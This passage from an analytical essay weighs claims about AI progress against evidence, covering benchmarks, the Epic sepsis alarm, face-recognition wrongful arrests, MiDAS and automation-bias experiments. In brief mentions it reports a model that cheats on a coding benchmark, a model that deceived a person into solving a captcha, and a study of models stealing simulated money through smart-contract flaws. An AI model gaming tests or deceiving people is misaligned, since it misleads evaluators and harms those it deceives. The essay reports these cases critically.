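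METR's time horizons show a similar pattern in software. In the November update, Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. Someone who expected one doubling a year, like Chloe in the earlier example, would have predicted about three hours by November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues estimated the doubling time at about 3.6 months. On tasks like these, there is so far no sign of the diminishing returns that Marcus expected.

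AI can settle famous mathematical problems but can't match one recent idea about how to train AI. One likely reason is that a computer can check every step of a proof, so thousands of agents can try different approaches and discard those that fail. It is harder to check whether a research question is worth asking, or whether a small improvement in a noisy experiment is real.

### What a benchmark score measures

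Much of the evidence for rapid progress comes from benchmarks, and critics doubt that these measure ability at all. One of the best known is SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix problems in real software. In *Import AI 455*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) calls it a reliable proxy for coding competence and notes that Mythos Preview scored 93.9%. He adds that errors in the tests themselves eventually limit how high scores can go. For example, about 6% of the labels used to check answers in ImageNet, an older test of image recognition, are wrong or ambiguous.

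METR's trial is a good reason to doubt that a high benchmark score means a model will be useful. The models its programmers used had impressive benchmark results. Becker and colleagues point out that benchmark tasks are usually self-contained, need little background knowledge and have answers that software can grade. A programmer who has worked on the same project for five years knows a great deal that the model does not, and must satisfy colleagues who care about more than whether the code passes a test.

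Models can also score well without doing the work. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol set a record of 88.8 on a test of command-line tasks in June, but OpenAI admits in its documentation that the model sometimes cheats (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*).

Benchmarks can also understate ability. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a model that scored 13.3% on a set of ARC puzzles, which test reasoning about unfamiliar problems. The official test software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. After researchers changed the software, the same model scored 38.3%, almost three times as high.

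These faults matter less for comparisons over time, provided the test and its set-up stay the same. Clark (2026) reports in *ImportAI 449* that the best Claude score on PostTrainBench, which measures how well agents can train other models, rose from 9.9% to 23.2% within about six months. Even if both scores are poor guides to what a company could do with the agents, the later model is very probably better at this kind of work.

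### Predictions with dates

A prediction with a date is easier to check than a general boast. But people tend to remember the most embarrassing predictions, so a few examples cannot show how often each side is wrong.

Geoffrey Hinton predicted in 2016 that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, but that deadline has passed and hospitals still employ them. OpenAI did better with its goal of building an "automated research intern", which it said in September 2026 that it had met. Gear Live (2026) complained that the company had set the goal, defined it, measured the results and published the grade. The definition was also generous, since it required only that the system carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system that often needs help could therefore still qualify. OpenAI's next target, an automated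 AI researcher by March 2028, will be a harder test.

Cautious forecasters have mostly underestimated the pace of AI progress. The AI Security Institute did so when it estimated a doubling time of eight months. Researchers at Anthropic did too, in a study of how much simulated money their models could steal by exploiting flaws in smart contracts, programs that control digital currency. The total was doubling every 1.1 months, and they expected the trend to level off eventually, but by May 2026 the doubling time for newer models had fallen to 0.7 months.

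In January, Cotra guessed that the time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. Her guess now looks much better than it did in the weeks after she made it. METR's figure of 27 hours comes from harder tasks, so the two are not strictly comparable, but she may have been premature in calling herself much too conservative.

In these examples, the optimists were wrong about jobs and working speed, which depend on colleagues, habits and regulations as well as on AI, while the pessimists were wrong about what models would be able to do in a test.

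### A discount for each kind of claim

The table gives rough discounts for someone who hears each claim in December 2026 and knows nothing else about the system. A 40% discount means believing 60% of what the speaker claims.

| Claim | Discount the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| The best AI can solve very hard mathematics problems | None |
| AI is rapidly improving at software tasks | None |
| The software flaws that AI reports are real | About 10% |
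| The flaws are as serious as AI rates them | About 40% |
| AI can take over well-defended networks | Unknown, because the AI Security Institute's tests had no active defenders |
| AI saves programmers as much time as they think | Large but uncertain; in METR's 2025 trial it cost them time |
| AI can do two-to-four-hour research tasks without help | About 50%, ranging from 20% to 75% by type of task |
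| AI can invent research methods as good as people's | At least 85%, based on one test |

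## How systems that fall short of their claims cause harm

The discounts in that table imply that AI does several things much less well than its makers or users believe. Gary Marcus argued in 2023 that this should not reassure people. His essay *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* separates the dangers of AI from those of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine about as versatile as a person. Marcus thought that language models had little to do with AGI, and he did not expect machines to improve themselves rapidly any time soon. His immediate worry was "MAI risk", the risk from mediocre AI that is unreliable but that huge numbers of people use and connect to other software.

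### Mediocre AI with access

Marcus thought that the damage people do often depends less on their intelligence than on their power, which often comes down to what they have access to. In principle, he wrote, a single idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world. The same applies to software. A chatbot that invents a bank account number does no harm if only a researcher sees it, but one that can also make payments could send someone's money to a stranger. When Marcus was writing, the company Adept had just raised $350 million to let language models operate almost any program.

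The number of errors that get through is the number of uses times the error rate times the share of errors that nobody catches. Suppose a small firm makes 10,000 payments with a program that gets 1 in 100 wrong, and an accountant catches nine out of ten mistakes. Ten wrong payments get through. Now suppose banks use a better program, which gets only 1 in 1,000 wrong, to make 10 million payments that nobody checks. Then 10,000 wrong payments get through. The better program does far more damage because people use it for many more payments and don't check them.

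Some of Marcus's examples don't fit his label. He mentions an OpenAI test in which a model tricked a person into solving a captcha, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated programs, and he warns of what criminals could do with such a model. The model in that test succeeded at deception, so his essay combines warnings about failure and misuse. If the software is worse than advertised, people who rely on it are in more danger, while criminals may get less out of it.

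### Ways for a system to fail

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), the computer scientist Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues criticized scholars, journalists and policymakers for debating whether AI systems are ethical without first asking whether they work. Many systems don't work, and Raji and colleagues used a set of case studies to classify the reasons. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), the forerunner of the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues, reprinted their classification.

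Some systems are built to do something impossible. A program whose makers say it can recognise future criminals from photographs of their faces will fail if faces carry no such information, however much data the makers collect.

Engineering failures happen when developers design a system badly, build it incorrectly or leave out a safety feature. In 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber had set the car's emergency braking to stay off while the computer was driving, to prevent erratic manoeuvres.

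Other systems pass their tests but fail after deployment because conditions change, someone attacks them, or people use them in ways the developers did not foresee. For example, face-recognition software may work well on passport photographs but badly on security camera images.

Communication failures occur when people exaggerate or misdescribe what a system can do. An example would be the vendor whose hospital program missed ten times as many drug allergies as advertised. The interim report warned that misleading advertising could become a substantial source of risk from general-purpose AI, partly because such systems are hard to test in a representative way.

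Strictly speaking, only communication failures are hype. A company can describe its product honestly and still hurt people through a design mistake, so more truthful marketing would solve only part of the problem.

### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection, and about one in three patients who die in American hospitals have it. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software is used by more than half of US hospitals, released a program that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the risk is high. Epic reported that, given one random patient who develops sepsis and one who does not, the program rates the first as riskier 76% to 83% of the time, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Statisticians call this measure the area under the curve, and random guessing would score 50%.

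Researchers at Michigan's own hospital tested the program on 38,455 hospital stays and got 63%, a result published in 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Patients had sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. The program missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67%, even though it sent alerts for 18% of all stays, according to a summary by NHLBI, the US institute for heart, lung and blood research. Only about 840 of the roughly 6,900 alerts were right, so doctors had to examine eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

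Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap to how Epic had defined sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals assign inconsistently, and had dated the onset to when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. So the program had learned to predict the cases that doctors recognised, at the time they recognised them. It also used antibiotics as one of its inputs. The Michigan researchers defined sepsis by patients' symptoms and test results, and gave the program no credit for alerts that came after a doctor had acted. Singh's criticism was that Epic had measured something of little use to a hospital, not that it had miscalculated.

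Errors like this are common in medical AI. Scientific American's *AI in Medicine Is Overhyped* describes a strange pattern in which published studies that train models on more data report lower accuracy. One reason is that researchers adjust a model after looking at the data reserved for the final test, which inflates its score, especially when there is little data. Another is that models that do badly tend to stay unpublished.

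The Epic study is good evidence of an exaggerated claim but weaker evidence of harm. Doctors also watch for sepsis themselves, so the 1,709 patients the program missed may still have been treated. The false alerts certainly took up staff time. To find out whether anyone died because of the program, researchers would have to compare similar hospitals with and without it.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The new version scored between 82% and 92%, about as well as Epic had said or better, while the old version scored between 65% and 84%.

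Most of the new version's alerts were still false, because sepsis is rare. At one of the four, MetroHealth in Cleveland, 1.8% of the patients in the analysis developed it. Of 10,000 such patients, 180 would have sepsis, and a program with a score of 92%, set to catch 60% of cases, would find 108 of them. It would also raise a false alarm for 4% of the other 9,820, or 393 people, so only about one alert in five would be right.

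The score also depends on what researchers count. The program recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the new version scored 86% when researchers counted each hospital stay once, but 62% when they counted every prediction separately. It gave about 24 false alerts for every true one under the second method. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise a score of 86% for an alarm that a nurse could truthfully call useless.

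By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version. Wong and colleagues add that more than 100 health care organisations were still using the old one, four years after the Michigan study.

### Arrests after a face-recognition match

In June 2021 Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, went with her daughter to deliver food to a military base. Guards checked her identification and detained her on warrants from Maryland, a state she had never visited. She spent six months in jail before prosecutors dropped the last charges. In *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, Lauren Yu and Nathan Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents her, explain that a bank investigator had sent a picture of a fraudster to an email list. Somebody on the list ran it through face-recognition software and replied with Williams's name. The investigator told police in one county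 that the match came from software, but told police in two others only that someone had "recognized" her. Detectives thought the pictures looked alike and did not check where she had been.

The best face-recognition systems make about one error in 1,000 in controlled conditions such as passport checks, but accuracy is much lower on surveillance images, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. *An Evaluation of Forensic Facial Recognition* (2023) tested two popular systems and found that accuracy fell from above 95% to as little as 65% when faces were blurred, partly hidden or shown in low-quality images. The experiment used computer-generated faces and a well-known collection of real ones, so it does not measure how often any police force gets a match wrong. The Washington Post's reporters say in a summary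 for the Online Journalism Awards' *Arrested by AI* that nobody has scientifically tested the reliability of the tools that police use.

Searching a large database is also harder than unlocking a phone. For example, a hypothetical program that wrongly matches one stranger in a million would produce about ten false matches when police compare a suspect's picture with 10 million photographs. These would be the ten people who look most like the suspect, so the mistake would be hard to spot. If police put one of them in a line-up with people who resemble the suspect less, a witness will probably choose the lookalike. Of the 14 known wrongful arrests in the United States after false matches, Yu and Wessler count at least seven that involved such a line-up.

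In wrongful arrests based on facial recognition, police often had evidence that should have stopped them. *Facial recognition systems are flawed and biased* (Lazzaro, 2025) summarises a Washington Post investigation of eight such arrests. Officers failed to check an alibi in six cases, and in one they ignored DNA and fingerprints pointing to someone else. Some described an unconfirmed result as a "100% match". Seven of the eight people were Black, and a 2019 study by the US standards agency NIST had found that the software could misidentify Black and Asian people up to 100 times as often as white men. A Florida man told police that he had been more than 300 miles from the crime, but they used the match to discredit his alibi, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*.

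Police chiefs have blamed their officers more than the facial recognition software. In 2023 Detroit police wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. The city's police chief blamed investigative lapses, Michigan Public (2023) reported. His predecessor had estimated three years earlier that the software would misidentify people about 96% of the time if officers relied on it alone. The vendor told Vice (2020) that it kept no figures on the software's accuracy in real use, and that a search returns hundreds of candidates, not a single match.

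Neither explanation is complete. The officers should have investigated further, but without the false match they would have had no reason to suspect a woman in another state. In Detroit, moreover, the exaggeration did not come from the vendor. If officers treat one face from a list of hundreds of possible matches as a certain match, they create the hype themselves, and public scepticism about the company's claims will not prevent the arrest.

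One of the most recent cases is still in court. Angela Lipps, from Tennessee, spent six months in jail in 2025 after software linked her to bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota. She says that she had never been to the state and that her bank records placed her in Tennessee at the time of the crimes. She sued in September 2026 (Ratanpal, 2026, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*). The former police chief has admitted errors in the investigation and said that officers should not have used the tool. The city denies her allegations and has asked the judge to dismiss the case. The software may not account for all six months, because part of the delay in moving her to North Dakota concerned a probation matter in Tennessee, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

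In November a federal judge in Kentucky let a similar suit go ahead, ruling that the constitution forbids an arrest that rests only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The detective's department already had a policy against such arrests, according to the complaint described in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

Fourteen wrongful arrests is a minimum, because most police departments don't have to report when they use face recognition, and defendants often never learn that software identified them. Nobody knows how many searches American police have run, so nobody can calculate how often a search leads to a wrongful arrest.

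### Harm from simple rules

Epic's programs and face-recognition software all use machine learning, which finds patterns in data instead of following rules a person wrote. The first Epic program used logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, which gives each clue a weight and adds them up. Its successor combines many small decision trees, and face recognition uses neural networks, the technology behind chatbots.

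An automated system can do serious harm without using machine learning. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan used a program called MiDAS to detect fraud among people claiming unemployment benefits. If a claimant's records did not match an employer's, MiDAS could treat the difference as fraud and impose a penalty with no human involved. The state then took money from people's wages and tax refunds. When officials later reviewed more than 20,000 of these automatic decisions, they found that about 93% were wrong. Raji and colleagues include MiDAS among their cases and acknowledge that not all such systems use machine learning.

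MiDAS fits Marcus's argument better than any chatbot does. It could do little more than compare records, but the state gave it the power to punish people. It is weaker evidence about the future of AI, since a government could have made the same mistake with a badly designed form.

### Crime that becomes cheaper without becoming cleverer

Misuse usually requires a tool that works, but a tool can help criminals just by doing ordinary work cheaply, so discounting claims about AI capability need not lower estimates of misuse. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, CyberScoop reported. Attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agency said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security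 practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a swindler writes scam emails by hand. Each email takes a dollar's worth of time, and one recipient in 1,000 sends $500. The swindler brings in an average of only 50 cents per email, so the scam loses money and the swindler gives up. A chatbot then writes the emails for a cent each. They are only half as convincing, so one recipient in 2,000 sends $500, but that still brings in an average of 25 cents per email. The scam is now profitable, so the swindler resumes, and a million emails lead to 500 victims.

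If a sceptic is right that the chatbot is ten times less convincing than this, one recipient in 20,000 pays. The swindler still earns 2.5 cents per email and sends the million emails, though the number of victims falls to 50. The scheme loses money only if fewer than one recipient in 50,000 pays. A large discount on capability therefore lowers the estimated damage but does not rule out the crime.

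Marcus quoted a similar forecast from Europol, the European police agency, which expected language models to make online fraud faster, more authentic and much more widespread. The British agency's report supports the forecast for hacking, but it also suggests that the harm is limited, because defenders can stop most of these attacks with measures they already know. An attack that required real ingenuity would be harder to stop, and estimates of that danger should still depend on how capable AI is.

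### When errors suit somebody

The police saw the cases of Williams and Lipps as mistakes because they wanted the real fraudsters. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer argue that errors can also serve the aims of whoever uses a system. They discuss the US State Department's "Catch and Revoke" programme, which uses AI to scan social media for posts by foreigners and to cancel visas. Such software will flag the wrong people. But Blix and Glimmer write that if the government wants more deportations and fewer critical posts, reaching many people matters more than reaching the right ones. A student who can't predict what the software will flag may stop posting about politics, even if none of her posts would have broken a rule.

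This is a plausible account of how fear works, but it is harder to show that officials want the errors. Blix and Glimmer mention the arrest of Mahmoud Khalil. Immigration agents believed the government had cancelled his student visa, and they arrested him even after learning that he was a permanent resident. That suggests indifference to a mistake, but people made the decision, so the example is weak evidence of whether the government prefers inaccurate software. It would be better evidence if officials had turned down a more accurate system, or kept one after learning how often it was wrong.

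Blix and Glimmer's other example is wages. An employer who can threaten to replace a translator with software has a stronger position in negotiations, even if the software translates worse. They compare this to cheap furniture and fast fashion, which took over much of the market despite falling apart sooner. A company might hire one licensed therapist to supervise ten chatbot conversations at once, or pay people with a few weeks' training to do what junior programmers did before.

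This can happen only if the software is good enough for customers to accept the result at the lower price. Suppose a translator charges $100 for a document, and software plus an hour of correction costs $40. Clients who need only a rough version will switch, but a court that needs an exact one will not. If the software is so bad that correcting it takes three hours, the saving disappears. Lower estimates of AI capability therefore reduce the estimated number of jobs under threat, but not to zero. Blix and Glimmer offer no wage figures, so the size of the effect remains open. An overall estimate of harm would also have to account for what customers gain from lower prices.

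### Whether the reply changes the subject

A sceptic about AI catastrophe could accept all of this and object that it is irrelevant to the original question, which was whether AI might kill most or all of humanity. A wrongful arrest after a false face-recognition match is no evidence either way. Someone who says that hype hides the real risk may have changed the meaning of "risk" partway through the argument.

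Some people who make this reply would agree with the sceptic that extinction is unlikely, and disagree mainly about which problems deserve attention. Bender and Hanna's essay in Scientific American calls present harms "the real threat" of AI and describes the danger to humanity as imagined. Raji and colleagues likewise considered fears of losing control of AI premature.

Failures of this kind do not become a catastrophe merely because there are many of them. A hospital can change the threshold on its alarm, and a court can release a prisoner and order the police to pay. Even 14,000 wrongful arrests, terrible as that would be, would leave a society able to correct its mistakes. When people wanted Marcus to rank the dangers, he rightly answered that sepsis kills fewer people than cancer, but that this is no reason to stop working on sepsis. These failures deserve work too, but they are not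 a reason to raise estimates of catastrophic risk from AI.

The objection is even stronger if we count only the harm that AI adds. Doctors missed cases of sepsis before Epic sold a sepsis alarm, and witnesses identified the wrong people long before facial recognition existed. A mediocre program that replaces something worse will reduce harm, even if it falls well short of its advertising.

A system that falls short of its claims could cause the kind of catastrophe that warnings about AI describe if it is used where one mistake could kill millions. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. The system had misidentified sunlight on clouds as missile launches. It was dangerous because its reports went to people who could start a nuclear war, even though it was not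 AI and hardly anyone would have called it intelligent.

An improved system could be more dangerous if people check it less. Suppose a warning system reports a nonexistent attack once every ten years, and officers recognise 99 out of 100 such alarms as false. The chance that one gets past them is 0.1% a year, or about 5% over 50 years. Their government then installs an AI system that raises half as many false alarms, but the officers come to trust it and recognise only 90 out of 100. The chance rises to 0.5% a year, or about 22% over 50 years. These figures are invented too, and a false alarm that reaches a president need not lead to war. But someone who learned that the new system was less accurate than its makers claimed and was already in use should worry more about a catastrophe.

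Infrastructure offers a less extreme example. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals around the world. No AI was involved, and most organisations recovered within days. The damage was widespread because so many computers ran the same software and failed together. Hundreds of hospitals that use one sepsis program also share its faults, but their patients fall ill at different times, so the errors are spread out. If many power companies let the same unreliable AI agent control their equipment, a single error could affect all of them on the same day. A winter blackout lasting weeks could kill a great many people, though far too few to amount to extinction.

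Marcus suggested another path to mass death, in which terrorists use language models to spread propaganda and plan attacks, leading to a nuclear war or the deliberate release of a germ worse than covid. He admitted that nobody knew how likely this was. A mediocre chatbot can produce propaganda, but helping someone make and release such a germ would take much more ability, so estimates of this path's likelihood should fall if AI is overhyped.

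The objection therefore holds for the documented cases. None of them came close to killing a large part of humanity, so someone who lowered their estimate of extinction risk after learning that AI was overhyped would have no reason to raise it again because of Epic or MiDAS. But the objection fails for nuclear warning systems and other machinery whose mistakes people may be unable to undo. If someone puts an unreliable system in charge there, its poor reliability adds directly to the chance of a catastrophe. A general who believes the sales pitch may do this, even though they might have refused had they known the system's true error rate.

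## How exaggerated claims change what people do

People who believe inflated claims about AI misjudge its risks and act on what they believe. A doctor may stop checking a program's advice, a company may release a product early to keep up with a boastful rival, and a government may prepare for the wrong danger or fail to prepare at all. If a general installs an unreliable warning system because its maker exaggerated its accuracy, the exaggeration is one of the causes of any resulting harm.

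### Why people stop checking

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's output and to disregard evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two kinds of mistake that researchers have found in aviation and similar work. People overlook problems the system fails to flag, and they follow its advice when that advice is wrong.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why good automation can make both mistakes more likely. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, whose designers often consider the operator unreliable and automate as much as they can. They leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

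Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happened on it. Requiring operators to write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also lose skills they don't use, so someone who used to run the plant well may be a beginner again by the time the machine fails. The machine may also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

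People become worse at catching a system's errors as the system becomes more reliable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training their operators, because the operators rarely have to step in.

There is some evidence of lost skill in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland whose clinics introduced AI that spots growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, they found at least one growth 28.4% of the time before it was introduced and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study covered only three months before and three months after the change, so a different mix of patients could also explain the drop.

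Bainbridge's argument applies to systems that work well. Hype can have a similar effect even when a system does not, because a user who has heard that it is nearly perfect may pay less attention from the first day.

### Experiments on overreliance

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* uses a mathematical model to explain why people put in less effort when they have a better AI. In a simplified version, a recruiter can always reach the right decision by reading a job application carefully, but she thinks this is worth the effort only if the AI has at least a 10% chance of being wrong. With an AI that is right 85% of the time, she reads every application and makes no mistakes. With one that is right 95% of the time, she follows its advice and gets 5% of her decisions wrong. If a vendor tells her that the 85% AI is 95% accurate, she stops reading and gets 15% wrong.

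To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 applications each for a job that required mathematical ability. The applications came from real people who had taken a mathematics test, so each had a right answer. Some recruiters had an AI that was 85% accurate, some had one that was 75% accurate, and others had a perfect one or none. Dell'Acqua told the recruiters who had an AI how accurate it was.

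Recruiters with the 75% program spent more time on each application and judged more accurately than those with the 85% program. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant on a ten-point scale that accounted for the recruiters' confidence, but not for the yes-or-no decision to interview someone. Both groups did better than recruiters with no AI, so these results don't support doing without AI.

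A high accuracy figure can make people careless even when it is true. Earlier experiments found that people rely more on a system if someone describes it as more accurate (cited in Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*), so vendors' figures can also affect how much people rely on their products.

Jones and colleagues studied whether experience corrects misplaced trust. In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, each with two possible answers. A separate group of students had got only 47% of the questions right, slightly worse than guessing. The participants then discussed five of their answers with an AI assistant and could change them. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the correct answer every time with some participants and half the time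 with others. With the rest, it always argued for the wrong answer.

When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a consistently right assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21%. In a second experiment, they never learned the correct answers and could not tell which assistant to trust. The wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the right one 38%. Participants also tended to trust the AI from the start, and their trust fell only when they saw it make mistakes. A good record could also mislead them, because an assistant that had been right four times could often persuade them of a false answer on the fifth question.

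Experts do better than students on questions in their own field, but they also follow bad advice. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%, and the most experienced radiologists' from 82% to 46%. The product was fictitious and made far more errors than real ones do, so these figures are a poor guide to ordinary screening. But the ten correct suggestions led radiologists to trust the product, roughly as an advertisement is meant to.

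In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology doctors an AI assistant that cited medical sources. The doctors answered each question alone, then saw the assistant's answer and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Seeing the assistant's answers led them to correct 110 wrong answers and to change 23 right answers to wrong ones.

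Doctors were more likely to follow the assistant when a citation seemed to support its answer, whether the answer was right or wrong. When the doctor was wrong and the assistant was right, the doctor switched to the right answer in 77% of cases with a citation that seemed to support it and 34% without one. When the doctor was right and the assistant was wrong, the doctor resisted the bad advice in 23 of 25 cases without a supporting citation, but in only 8 of 23 with one. These last two samples are small, but the difference between them is very large.

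Training may not be enough to prevent this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Those given ordinary ChatGPT advice scored 84.9% on six written cases, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73.3%. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat.

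Paying people for accurate answers may help more. According to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people almost entirely stopped admitting that they didn't know an answer when they had access to AI advice that was usually wrong. When the experimenters paid for accuracy, people asked the AI less often and answered more accurately.

Any assessment has to weigh these drawbacks against what AI contributes. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, which Sánchez also reviews, radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual method of having two radiologists read each scan.

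### A million decisions

Suppose an insurer uses an AI tool to make a million decisions a year, and its staff check them. The vendor advertises an error rate of 1%, and the insurer assumes that its staff will catch 90% of the errors. In fact the tool gets 5% wrong. The table shows how many errors remain if the staff believe the vendor and if they know the true rate. All the figures are invented.

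| | Errors by the tool | Share that staff catch | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the insurer expects | 10,000 | 90% | 1,000 |
| True error rate, trusting staff | 50,000 | 50% | 25,000 |
| True error rate, informed staff | 50,000 | 95% | 2,500 |

When staff trust the tool, 25 times as many errors remain as the insurer expects, because the tool makes five times as many errors as advertised and the staff miss five times the expected share of them. An analyst who corrected the error rate but still assumed that the staff would catch 90% would predict 5,000 remaining errors, a fifth of the actual number.

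Suppose an analyst at a research institute works out the true error rate and how much the staff trust the tool, but tells nobody. She should raise her estimate of the harm from 1,000 errors to 25,000, but the insurer's customers suffer the same 25,000 errors as before. If she publishes her findings and the staff believe them, the harm itself falls to 2,500 errors. An analyst who privately lowers her view of AI's reliability should therefore raise her estimate of harm, but if users lower their view too, the actual harm falls.

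The experiments suggest that a catch rate of 50% is realistic. Chanda and colleagues' doctors kept their own right answer in 65% of the cases where the assistant wrongly disagreed with them, and the inexperienced radiologists did much worse. A rate of 95% is optimistic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accurate expectations as a possible remedy for automation bias, and *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites studies in which people relied less on language models that expressed uncertainty. But Jones and colleagues' students needed to see the right answers, and an insurer may not discover a wrong decision for years.

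Distrust can also cause errors. If suspicious staff wrongly overturn 1% of the 950,000 decisions the tool gets right, they would add 9,500 errors, for a total of 12,000. That is about half as many as with trusting staff but far more than 2,500. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when given the perfect AI, apparently because they were more inclined to overrule it. Users need the true error rate, preferably for each kind of decision, rather than a general warning that AI is overhyped.

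### Spending, and the pressure to release early

An insurer that wants to catch 95% of the errors has to pay people to look for them. In *What Kind of Bubble is AI?*, Doctorow argued in 2023 that paying for those checks was incompatible with what AI companies were telling investors. He wrote that a radiologist who uses AI safely should study each X-ray for as long as before, then look again if the AI disagrees. That makes radiology more accurate but also more expensive. The companies were promising that customers could do the same work with fewer people, and those customers might dismiss the staff who would have caught the mistakes.

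Hype could plausibly cause harm this way, because a manager who believes the error rate is 1% has less reason to keep the people who check the AI's work. But Doctorow was wrong to assume that careful use must cost more. In the Swedish trial, AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. They found more cancers than with the usual method, and no more cancers came to light between screening rounds. The trial's organisers had measured the effects on both workload and cancer detection, whereas a company that cuts staff because of a sales presentation has no such evidence.

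Researchers exaggerate too, and Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, attributes much of the hype to how they work and are funded. Most AI funding comes from private investors who expect quick results, which gives researchers a reason to overstate the novelty and pace of their work and to play down problems with safety and reliability. The Chinese company Baidu, for example, cheated on the ImageNet test to advertise a better result. Vague language also contributes to the hype. AlphaZero's developers described the game-playing program as working "without human knowledge", although people who understood the game had designed it.

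Thais argues that such claims influence other researchers, who stop studying a problem if they believe it is solved. When they believe that ever larger models will soon lead to AGI, they and their funders neglect other approaches. Thais says research on controlling AGI is one of the fields that benefit from this belief, and contrasts its funding with the relatively small amounts for groups that work on AI's present harms. Thais supports the argument with examples but does not estimate how much of the spending would have happened without the hype.

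A rival's hype can also make a company release a product too early, even if the company doesn't exaggerate its own progress. Suppose a company has a system that is nearly ready, and another month of testing would save it an expected $20 million in damages. It sees a 10% chance that a rival will launch first within that month, which would lose it $100 million in sales. Waiting has an expected cost of $10 million, so the company keeps testing. The rival then boasts that its own system is almost finished, and the company raises its estimate to 30%. Waiting now has an expected cost of $30 million, so the company launches immediately, whether or not the boast was true.

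### Did the warnings speed up the race?

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Gary Marcus argues that people who warned of catastrophe and said superhuman AI was only a few years away sped up the whole industry, though they wanted to slow it down. They sounded independent of the companies, so their predictions amounted to free publicity. He also worries that if dangerous AI does arrive later, people who have heard too many false alarms will ignore a real warning.

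Fear of AI was one of the reasons for founding OpenAI, which is the best evidence for part of this charge. Without that fear there might have been fewer companies in the race, or at least different ones.

It is much less clear that the warnings explain the scale of the spending. More than 700 million people use ChatGPT every week, according to Jones and colleagues. A company that expects to sell software to hundreds of millions of people has enough reason to hurry without the warnings, and so do its competitors.

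Marcus's premise that the predictions were wildly exaggerated has also weakened. His essay lists AI's failings as of the summer of 2025, when he saw no evidence that AI could compete with human scientists except in menial work such as completing code. By November 2026 AI had proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. He was right that the models were unreliable, and many still are, but people who expected rapid progress were less mistaken than he thought. This doesn't refute the charge, because an accurate warning can start a race too. If a government believes that a rival may soon build a decisive weapon, it may hurry to build one first, whether or not the belief is true.

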